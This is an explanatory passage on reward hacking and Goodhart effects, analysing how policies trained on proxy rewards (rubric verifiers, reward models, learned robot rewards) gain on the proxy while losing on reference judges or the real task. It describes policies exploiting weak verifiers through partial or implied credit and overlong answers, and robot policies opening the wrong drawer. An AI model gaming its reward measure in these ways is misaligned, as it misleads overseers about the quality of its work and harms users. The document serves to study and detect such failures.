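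A team can check whether its training was light enough for the approximation to hold. If both policies had the same b, training on measure A should change measure B by as much as training on measure B changes measure A. In the chatbot table, policy A loses a point of friendliness compared with the starting policy, while policy B gains a point of detail. These changes have opposite signs, which the approximation can't produce, so it doesn't describe those policies.

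### What agreement between measures shows

If a lead mostly reflects disagreement, a small lead might seem reassuring. Agreement does limit how much two measures can differ in quality. Suppose they correlate at r over the starting policy's outputs. On the standardised scale, the difference between their scores has variance 1 + 1 − 2r. No variable can have a covariance with the (standardised) true objective larger than its own standard deviation, so

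|correlation of measure 1 with truth − correlation of measure 2 with truth| ≤ √(2(1 − r)).

| Correlation between the measures | Largest possible difference in their correlations with the truth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

Two measures that correlate at 0.9 can still correlate with the true objective in opposite directions. If the objective is exactly what the measures disagree about, one can correlate with it at +0.22 and the other at −0.22. Light training would then help users if it used the first measure and harm them if it used the second, even though the measures agree about most answers.

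Two proxies can correlate strongly with each other and still correlate negatively with what they are meant to measure. For example, two ratings might correlate at 0.9 because both are higher for longer answers, while each correlates at −0.5 with what users want. A third rating with the same fault would agree with the first two, but its agreement would not be evidence that any of them measures what users want.

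Agreement between measures becomes much more useful once the team has checked one of them against the true objective. If measure 1 has a correlation of 0.8 with the true objective and 0.9 with measure 2, then measure 2 must have a correlation of at least 0.46 with the true objective. The information about quality comes from the 0.8, which the team can't get from a cross-evaluation table.

### Hackable measures

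Correlations describe typical outputs. A stricter standard would require that switching policies never raises the proxy score while lowering the score on the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when this standard can be met. They call two measures hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the measures rank in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

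This is the pattern in the chatbot table, where each policy beats the other on its own measure. If two policies show mutual self-preference, their measures are therefore hackable. The definition treats the measures symmetrically, so it doesn't identify which one is bad.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is truly worth 1 point, and the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans or skips each room, this proxy is unhackable. A plan that earns more proxy points than another cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the kitchen can at most cancel that advantage in true value. But if the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (true value 2).

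The first proxy is no longer safe once the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The attic policy scores higher on the proxy (0.5 against 0) but has a lower true value (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that two measures are unhackable over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, only if one measure is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the formal result includes both.

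The geometry from the earlier discussion of optimal policies shows why. Each policy is a point in a solid, and each measure is an arrow along which its score rises. Let u and v be the arrows for two measures, scaled to length 1. A small step in the direction u − v from a point inside the solid raises the score on u's measure and lowers the score on v's, both in proportion to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows. This works unless the angle is zero, which means the measures rank all policies identically, or one measure is constant and its arrow has no length.

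Excluding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem only requires that policies can vary slightly in every direction. It still holds if we keep only policies whose proxy scores are close to the best, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in each state.

This result doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues show that for any measure on a finite list, there is another that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither constant on the list nor equivalent to the first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original statement left out: the policies' points must not all lie on one line. This excludes lists of two policies, where two measures can only give the same ranking, give opposite rankings or include a tie. A cross-evaluation table is also a finite list, so its measures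 may never conflict within the table, though they could still conflict over policies outside it.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A measure of how well a robot washes dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but nobody expects training to find that policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked.

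*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the best one for the proxy and a reference policy. If the reference is the starting policy, the question becomes whether training on the proxy made the policy worse. Answering even this narrower question requires true values, because in the chatbot example policy A passes if users want detail and fails in the other two cases.

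### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In reinforcement learning, it usually means that the true value rises at first and later falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

For example, the vacuum cleaner might have 60 minutes to divide between the lounge and the bedroom. The proxy gives 2 points for each minute in the lounge and 1 for each minute in the bedroom, while the true values are 1 and 2. Starting from no cleaning, the proxy rises fastest if two lounge minutes are added for every bedroom minute. When the hour is full, the lounge has 40 minutes and the bedroom has 20, so the proxy score is 100 and the true value is 80. The proxy can then rise further only if minutes move from the bedroom to the lounge. At 60 lounge minutes, the proxy score is 120 and the true value has dropped to 60.

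If the true values were 3 and 2 instead, the last stage of the same training would raise the true value from 160 to 180. The proxy scores would be the same in both cases.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the general case geometrically. While a policy is inside the solid of possible policies, it can follow the proxy's arrow, and the true value rises as long as that arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true objective's arrow. At a face of the solid, training has to turn and move along the face, and the new direction may lower the true value. Each further face forces another turn, which may also lower it.

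To see how common this is, the researchers built many small simulated worlds, including grids and randomly generated environments. In each, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make a series of proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. This figure depends on the mix of proxies, some of which were very close to the true reward, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people design or learn.

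The paper also contains a theorem that can be applied to leads. Suppose policy P beats policy Q on a proxy, and let r be the difference in their scores divided by the distance between their points in the solid. If r is at least sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow, then P scores at least as well as Q on every true objective within an angle θ of the proxy.

In the last stage of the vacuum example, the proxy gains 20 points over a distance of 28.3, a ratio of 0.71. Dividing this by the length of the proxy's arrow, √5 or 2.24, gives the sine of about 18 degrees, so the gain is a real improvement for every true objective within 18 degrees of the proxy. That includes true values of 3 and 2, which are 7 degrees away, but not 1 and 2, which are 37 degrees away and were the case where the true value fell.

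So a lead is more informative when it is large relative to how much behaviour changed. But the team still needs an upper limit on the angle, which has to come from outside the table, for example from expert judgements of some policies. Caution also reduces reward, and the early-stopping method, which relies on such a limit, lost between 10 and 44 per cent of it on average, depending on the environment.

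### Training for one objective and being judged by another

Gans proves a related result about language models. A developer scores each answer on several criteria and trains on one weighting of them, but users later judge the answers by a different weighting. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Training objective (80% helpfulness, 20% safety) | Later objective (30% helpfulness, 70% safety) |
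|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Answer Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Answer Z | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a very small KL penalty, the trained policy almost always gives answer X. It scores 0.48 on the later objective, 0.23 below answer Y. Gans calls this shortfall a "capability tax" and proves that it is positive whenever the two objectives have different best answers and the penalty is small enough.

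In a cross-evaluation table, this tax would appear as a lead. A policy trained on the later objective would give answer Y and score 0.71 on that objective, beating the other policy by the same 0.23. The theorem also applies in the other direction, where the tax is 0.78 − 0.56 = 0.22, so it gives no reason to prefer either objective.

The tax also doesn't show that training did harm. If the starting policy chose each answer a third of the time, it would score 0.43 on the later objective, so training on the earlier objective raised its score by 0.05. The tax is large because Gans compares the policy with the best possible answer. The starting policy falls 0.28 short of that answer's score.

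Gans's alternative is to leave the model general and choose among its answers once the objective is known. The theorem assumes this always finds the best answer. That would require a good way to score answers, and many samples if the best one is rare. When a developer can't meet these requirements, Gans suggests a stronger penalty, which limits the loss if the objective changes or if the reward model was wrong from the start.

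### What a lead is good for

A lead does show that training can raise the measure. No practical network could learn the random-number measure from examples, because the scores of answers it has seen can't be used to predict the scores of new ones. If a policy leads on answers to new prompts, the measure must have some pattern that a network can learn. This matters because a measure that no policy can learn is useless for training, however well it tracks the true objective.

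A lead also shows that the policies behave differently, since two identical policies would tie. For some purposes this is all the team needs. The survival rule in Habitats, for example, suits a search for varied skills, even if nobody has decided which skills will be useful.

Finding no lead can be more informative than finding one, especially if the team has calculated the expected lead first. With b = 5 and a correlation of 0.2, perfect training on standardised measures would give a lead of about 0.16. If the measured lead is close to zero with a narrow interval, training probably fell short. With a correlation of 0.95, the expected lead is only 0.01, so failing to find it is very weak evidence that training fell short.

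Even if a policy clearly fails to score best on its own reward measure, that isn't evidence that the measure is a poor way to judge behaviour. The sparse charging-dock reward described its task exactly, but a policy trained on it could easily score lower on it than a policy trained with denser guidance. The team should then train on the other policy's measure and keep the dock reward for scoring the results.

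## Do gains on the trained measure appear on other measures?

A lead compares a policy with its rivals. To find out whether training on one measure also helped on the others, we need to compare the policy with the one it started from. Training on measure i changes the score on measure j by

F(i,j) − F(0,j),

where F(0,j) is the starting policy's score. If measure j rises along with measure i, the two measures share the gain. If measure j stays where it was, the gain is confined to measure i. If measure j falls, the policy has paid for its gain with a loss elsewhere. In the chatbot example, the two measures shared policy B's gain, whereas policy A paid for its extra detail with a point of friendliness.

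When both measures improve, the other measure usually improves less than the trained one, which isn't suspicious in itself. Under light training, a standardised measure that correlates at 0.5 with the trained one gains half as much, even if both measures are excellent. If it gains much less than that, or falls, training has probably moved the policy towards outputs on which the measures disagree more than they did at the start.

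### When metrics became rewards

The problem is older than reward models. Translation researchers compare systems using automatic scores called evaluation metrics, such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers began to train on such metrics. They had trained networks to predict the next word of a human text but judged them by a metric, and training on the metric itself was meant to remove this mismatch. Ranzato and colleagues tried this for translation in 2016, Rennie and colleagues for image captions in 2017, and Paulus and colleagues for summaries in 2018.

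Some of the resulting networks wrote text that scored well but wasn't fluent. A score based on counting matching words depends on using the right vocabulary and hardly at all on whether the words form a sentence, so a policy can raise its score while its grammar gets worse. Researchers limited this problem by mixing in ordinary next-word training or by adding further rewards by hand. According to Gehrmann, later metrics that compared meaning instead of wording reduced it significantly.

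Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both score the quality of an output, although reward models usually cover a broader range of tasks. Yet papers in one field seldom cite the other, so researchers can overlook useful measures. In one small experiment, CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, picked the better of two translations from English into Chinese in 86 per cent of hard cases, against 80 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, however, CometKiwi scored 59 per cent and GPT-4o 77. A team that needs another measure for cross-evaluation may therefore find a good one among existing metrics, as long as nobody has trained the policies on it.

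A system can also exploit a metric without any training by producing many translations and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the translation's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates will on average score about 3.5 points above the mean, but half of that is error, just as the best of many checkpoints scores well partly through luck. A second metric with independent errors would on average put the chosen translation about 1.8 points above the mean, which matches its true quality. A second metric with the same errors as the first would still put it 3.5 points above.

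### Training against a weak verifier and a strong one

To train a language model to answer medical questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A criterion might require the answer to list at least three symptoms. A second language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested whether gains on this reward persist when the verifier changes. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. The verifier was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They did one training run for each of the four combinations of prompt set and verifier.

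The researchers used a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as a reference measure, meaning one that they trust more than the training measure and keep out of training. The panel marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent in both subjects.

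The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. At each one, they took the criteria that the training verifier now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose a policy gains credit for three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. All three judges reject the criterion with weight 3, and only one judge rejects the criterion with weight 2. A split panel doesn't count as a rejection, so the exploitation rate is 3/10. The researchers therefore consider the rate a lower bound on the share of undeserved credits.

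| | Weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate covers only new credits, so a rate of 65 per cent doesn't mean that 65 per cent of the policy's score is undeserved. Part of the rise could also be due to chance. The policy writes new answers at each checkpoint, so some criteria switch from unmet to met by luck. While the policy is improving quickly, genuine improvements outnumber these lucky credits. Once improvement slows, luck accounts for a larger share of new credits, and the rate can rise even if the policy hasn't learned any new ways to exploit the measure.

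In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then slipped to 0.35. The weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. Both scores therefore rose for roughly the first half of training, but after that the panel's score stalled or fell slightly while the verifier's score continued to rise. This later stage is overoptimisation, in which the training measure keeps rising while a reference measure stalls or falls.

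### A check on a separate benchmark

The panel used the training rubrics, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They used 1,000 of the conversations, and GPT-4.1 marked the responses.

| Training step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
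| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then fell. The paper reports a loss of 25 per cent of the gain, but its scores imply about 19 per cent. Either way, the policy finished well above its starting point. The policy trained with the strong verifier gained more, and its score levelled off after step 350.

Each condition had only one run, and the paper's confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't account for random variation between training runs. Of the four conditions, the researchers repeated only the medical run with the weak verifier, using models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In both, the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the result in that condition is less likely to be due to chance.

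When the researchers compared all the markers with human experts, the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on an accuracy scale that weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so by this test it was as accurate as the panel members. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the strong-verifier runs may therefore have been deserved. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is much stronger, since it scored 76.3 and 74.5. Training with the two verifiers gave very different results, although their scores on ordinary answers were only 4 to 6 points apart.

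The researchers sorted 53,447 rejected credits by the type of mistake the verifier made. In 36 per cent, the criterion asked for several things and the verifier gave credit for an answer that included only some of them. In 35 per cent, the verifier gave credit for something that the answer implied but never stated. For example, it might accept a recommendation when the criterion also required the reason for it. In the remaining 29 per cent, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in almost the same proportions.

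A panel of three large models is expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how probable the same answers would be without the rubric. The difference between the two average log-probabilities shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric the way it writes with it. Within each of the four runs, this difference correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It also indicated a stopping point within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the weak verifier's score didn't indicate any.

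### The same judges without the rubric

So far the judges had all used a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the final medical policy from the strong-verifier run with its starting policy, both with and without one. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the starting policy on 78.4 per cent when they did not.

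On 432 prompts, a majority of judges reached a clear verdict under both methods, and the verdicts differed on 312 of them. In 304 of those, the judges preferred the trained policy when using the rubric and the starting policy when comparing without it. Only the instructions had changed, so a difference in the judges' capability can't explain the disagreement. When a reward measure uses a language model as a judge, the instructions are part of the measure, and changing them can reverse the result.

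The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| | Starting policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The policy improved on completeness but got worse on everything else. This may be because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for the second. The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and a longer answer has more chances both to include what the rubric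 rewards and to be wrong. The researchers note that these figures show a correlation and don't establish the cause.

The rubric-free comparison isn't neutral either. The researchers asked the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and told them to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. Rubric training produces long lists, so this guidance probably made the reversal larger. The 78.4 per cent therefore depends on the wording of the instructions, though that doesn't make the judges wrong, since many patients would agree with the guidance.

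On HealthBench prompts the reversal was weaker. The trained policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and a third of prompts showed the same conflict, compared with 70 per cent of the original prompts. In HealthBench rubrics, 22.5 per cent of the weight is on errors and unwanted content. The overall rating also fell less under the strong verifier than under the weak one, by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

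### Following two judges through training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, had two judges mark each policy's answers every 20 training steps. They did this because a comparison at the end of training can't show when gains on the trained measure stopped appearing on other measures. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, which also supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took no part in training and costs about twenty times as much to use. Both marked answers to prompts from outside the training collection, taken from HealthBench-Hard for the medical policy and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions, for the science policy.

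When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, the scores from GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the judges widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak of 67.5 per cent.

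Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because one judge may be stricter than the other. A constant bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, so it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The researchers acknowledge that this argument is limited because a judge's errors may change as the policy changes. If the stronger judge unfairly marked down bullet points, for example, its scores would fall as the policy used more of them, even if the answers were getting better. The researchers also examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini overcredited and how the policy's writing changed, and found signs of template-like answers in both.

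Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at every training step. The policy then can't rely on any one criterion being rewarded each time. All the answers to a prompt within a step face the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable, and the final evaluation uses the full rubric. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B in science over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria left out | Reward on training rubrics | Stronger judge, new prompts |
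|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 96.3 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 95.7 | 57.4 |

The three policies differ by at most 1.5 points on their training reward, but by 7 points when scored by the stronger judge. A team that looked only at the training reward would have had almost no reason to prefer one policy. In medicine, the benefit for the same model was smaller, at 1.0 and 2.0 points, and retraining alone can produce differences of that size. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model in medicine, leaving out half the criteria made no difference.

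This experiment supports the finding of Mahmoud and colleagues, but it isn't a fully independent confirmation. Both teams include researchers from Scale AI, and both used GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. The policies and reference judges differed.

### Steering with one reward model, scoring with another

A policy's outputs can change without any training of its network. In *inference-time alignment*, a reward model influences the choice of words while the language model writes. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* proposes a way to reshape the reward for this purpose. For each prompt it calculates a threshold, then pushes the rewards of responses above the threshold towards a fixed maximum and the rest towards zero. To check that the benefit wasn't specific to one reward model, the researchers steered with one and scored the responses with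 another:

| Steered by | Scored by | Original reward | Reshaped reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −0.66 | 0.31 |
| Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.52 | 0.06 |

Reshaping raised the other reward models' scores in all three cases. In the first row, the score from Skywork-Llama itself rose by 0.17, from 1.87 to 2.04, while the score from Skywork-Qwen rose by 0.20. But the table compares only two ways of steering and has no row for the unsteered model, so it can't show whether steering as a whole raised or lowered the second model's score.

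The researchers suggest that the last difference is smallest because those two reward models disagree most. UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen ordered 40 per cent of response pairs differently, against 31 per cent for UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Llama. The explanation is plausible, but these numbers can't be used to test it, because the 0.31 and the 0.06 are in different units and the two rows used different steering methods.

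Another experiment in the same paper shows that steering a model more strongly can turn a gain on other measures into a loss. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B at increasing strengths and asked GPT-4 to compare 300 of its responses with those of the unsteered model. At the lowest strength, the reward rose with no apparent problems. At higher strengths, the average reward rose further, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40 per cent. Capping the reward for each word-piece at 2 prevented this fall but led to a lower score on the reward model.

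### How an average can hide losses

All these results are averages over many outputs. An average can rise on every measure even if hardly any single output improves on all of them. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, a paper on image generation, propose two rates that reveal this. For each prompt, they compare the trained policy's image with the starting policy's image on K measures:

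Joint Domination Rate = share of images that are at least as good on all K measures and better on at least one

Joint Collapse Rate = share of images that are at least as bad on all K measures and worse on at least one

Here are invented changes in score for four images on two measures:

| | Change on measure 1 | Change on measure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | +8 | −1 |
| Image 2 | −1 | +8 |
| Image 3 | +2 | −1 |
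| Image 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | +2 | +1.25 |

No image improved on both measures, so the Joint Domination Rate is 0, even though the rise in both averages suggests a shared gain. Image 4 got worse on both, so the Joint Collapse Rate is 25 per cent.

The two rates are more informative compared with each other than taken separately, because each depends on how often the measures agree. Suppose training did nothing and every difference between two images was luck. With four unrelated measures and no ties, an image would score better on all four one time in sixteen, or 6.25 per cent, and worse on all four equally often. If the measures always agreed, both rates would be 50 per cent. Adding a measure that disagrees with the others can lower both rates without any change in the images.

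Ba and colleagues used four learned measures. CLIP and ICT mainly score how well an image matches its text prompt, while HPS and HP score how much people would like it. When the researchers trained an image generator on CLIP alone, CLIP rose by 3.4 per cent in the first 200 steps and the other three measures moved by less than 0.3 per cent. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3 per cent and ICT 6.2 per cent, but HPS had fallen by 2.8 per cent and HP by 4.4 per cent.

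They also trained one policy on each measure and cross-evaluated all four, using the best checkpoint of each. The entries are the percentage of images that score higher than the starting policy's:

| Trained on | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.6 | 49.0 | 46.8 | 47.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| ICT | 47.1 | 57.0 | 48.7 | 36.8 | 7.7 | 10.2 |
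| HPS | 37.1 | 50.1 | 88.3 | 41.7 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| HP | 44.3 | 52.5 | 57.3 | 90.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |

All four columns show self-preference, because the policy trained on each measure has the highest win rate on it. Nine of the other twelve win rates are below 50 per cent. The policies trained on CLIP and ICT made more images worse on all four measures than better on all four. The policy trained on HP also gained on ICT and HPS, more additional measures than any other policy.

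A measure's accuracy doesn't fully predict whether gains on it will appear on other measures. In a test on people's choices between images, HP picked the preferred image 88.5 per cent of the time, ICT 87.6, HPS 72.9 and CLIP 60.3. ICT was nearly as accurate as HP, yet the policy trained on ICT won less than half the time on each of the other measures.

In the table of average scores, however, the policy trained on HPS beats the one trained on ICT on the ICT measure, by 0.8987 to 0.8986. The lead on ICT is therefore −0.0001, which is so small that it is best treated as unresolved. On CLIP, the policy trained on HPS has a higher average score than the starting policy, 0.350 against 0.337, but wins on only 37 per cent of images. These results can both be true if a minority of images gained much more than the rest lost, as in the invented example. The starting policy may also have been scored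 differently in the two tables.

The paper's own method trains on several measures at once and drops those whose images start to deteriorate. It makes 48.0 per cent of images better on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2 per cent for the policy trained on HP alone, and the paper presents this as an improvement of 11 percentage points. But the 36.2 per cent figure is too low to fit the win rates. The HP policy won on ICT for 52.5 per cent of images and failed to win on HP for only 9.7 per cent, so at least 43 per cent or so must have won on both. Unless the two tables treat ties differently, the true improvement is about 5 points at most.

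Ten human annotators also compared the new method's images with those of other policies. They preferred the new method to the starting policy 76 per cent of the time, to the policy trained on HPS 74 per cent of the time, and to the policy trained on HP 61 per cent of the time. The HPS policy therefore did barely better against the new method than the starting policy did, although its images had scored higher on HPS than the starting policy's in 88 per cent of cases. The HP policy did clearly better than either. This evidence is indirect, because the annotators compared these three policies only with the new method, not with one another. It suggests that most of the gain on HPS did not carry over to human preferences, while at least part of the gain on HP did.

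## Can a policy gain on its own measure and at the task, yet learn a wrong behaviour?

In the rubric experiments, the reference measure eventually stalled or fell while the training measure kept rising, so a team that tracked both could see the problem. Luo and colleagues found a case where comparing the two measures does not reveal the problem. They trained simulated robot policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The training measure and the success rate both rose, but the policies also became much more likely to open the wrong drawer.

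The training measure came from a reward model that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced in *Robometer* (2026). Robometer is a network that takes a video of a robot and a written instruction, and estimates the robot's progress on the task and the probability that it succeeded. Its developers trained it on more than a million recordings. Luo and colleagues gave it eight frames from each attempt and used the success probability at the last frame as the reward.

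For comparison, they trained other policies on completion, which the simulator calculates as the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 millimetres, with a maximum of 1. An attempt succeeds if that drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot pulls that drawer more than 20 millimetres further. In most other failures, the robot makes little progress with any drawer.

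The experiment used two starting policies. The supervised start, which had learned only from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The warm start, used with a different cabinet layout, had already learned from reward models, including Robometer. It succeeded in 23.0 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6 per cent. Each training run lasted 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The researchers then scored the final policies on 512 evaluation seeds, using the same seeds for every policy with the same start.

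### The two-by-two table

These are the average gains over five training runs per measure from the supervised start:

| | Robometer score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Robometer | +0.137 | +10.2 points |
| Trained on completion | +0.062 | +13.9 points |

All ten runs began with the same policy, so the difference between two gains equals the difference in final scores. The Robometer policies lead by 0.075 on Robometer's score, with a 95 per cent interval of ±0.032. The completion policies lead by 3.7 points on success, but the interval runs from about 0 to 7.6. Luo and colleagues later added three runs per measure. With all eight runs per measure, the leads are 0.056 ± 0.032 and 4.5 ± 3.3 points, so both intervals exclude zero.

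The second column reports the success rate, which differs slightly from the measure that the completion policies trained on. A drawer that ends 40 millimetres open earns partial credit in training but counts as a failure here. Apart from that difference, both measures show self-preference, and each kind of training also raised the other measure. A team that saw only this table could reasonably conclude that Robometer is a slightly less effective substitute for completion.

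Among policies trained from the warm start, no group clearly gained the most on Robometer's score. The five Robometer policies gained 0.061, and three policies trained on a version of completion that gives reward at every step gained 0.056, a difference of 0.006 ± 0.022. The completion policies were ahead on success by 4.9 ± 3.0 points.

Another set of policies, trained on Robometer's score multiplied by a verifier's output, scored 0.034 ± 0.022 higher on Robometer than the policies trained on Robometer alone. The verifier is a small classifier trained to recognise success from the simulator's records. Perfect training on Robometer alone would have reached the highest available Robometer score, so 40 rounds were evidently not enough.

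### What the two columns leave out

The success rate treats every failure alike. Counting wrong-drawer failures separately gives a different picture of the policies from the supervised start. The table includes policies trained on RoboReward-8B, another reward model for robots. All entries are changes in percentage points:

| Trained on | Success | Wrong-drawer failure | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
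|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

After Robometer training, the policies succeeded in about 27 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 25 per cent. Variation between training runs doesn't explain the difference between the measures, because wrong-drawer failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by between −0.4 and +4.1 points in the five completion runs. The last column also rules out the possibility that the completion policies open the upper drawer just as often, but in attempts that aren't counted as wrong-drawer failures because they open the middle one too.

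The warm-start policies showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8 points under Robometer and fell by 1.6 points under completion. Luo and colleagues used the same evaluation seeds before and after training, so they could follow individual attempts. Of the attempts in the five Robometer runs that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

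These changes also explain why the Robometer policies had almost no lead on their own measure. In the warm-start study, successes scored 0.65 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.70 and other failures 0.14. Both kinds of training removed about 12 points of other failures, and Robometer's score rises by a similar amount whether those attempts become successes or wrong-drawer failures. The expected gains are

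Robometer policies: 0.084 × (0.65 − 0.14) + 0.038 × (0.70 − 0.14) ≈ 0.064

Completion policies: 0.133 × (0.65 − 0.14) − 0.016 × (0.70 − 0.14) ≈ 0.059

The measured gains were 0.061 and 0.056. (The calculation is less accurate for the policies trained with the verifier, where it gives 0.076 and the measured gain was 0.096.) So two policies can differ substantially in how often they open the wrong drawer and still get almost the same Robometer score.

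The researchers then ran the policies from the supervised start, without further training, on a physical robot arm with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They tested three runs per measure for 40 trials each, and the starting policy for 120 trials.

| | Success | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

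The gap in wrong-drawer failures is 14.2 points, but its size is uncertain because the interval runs from about 4 to 25. Its direction is better established, since every Robometer run had more of these failures in 40 trials (9 to 11) than any completion run (3 to 5).

### Why both outcomes become more common

The covariance rule for light training also applies to a property that an attempt either has or lacks, such as ending in a wrong-drawer failure. With a KL penalty of strength b, the share of attempts with a particular outcome becomes approximately

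old share × (1 + (mean score for that outcome − mean score for all attempts)/b).

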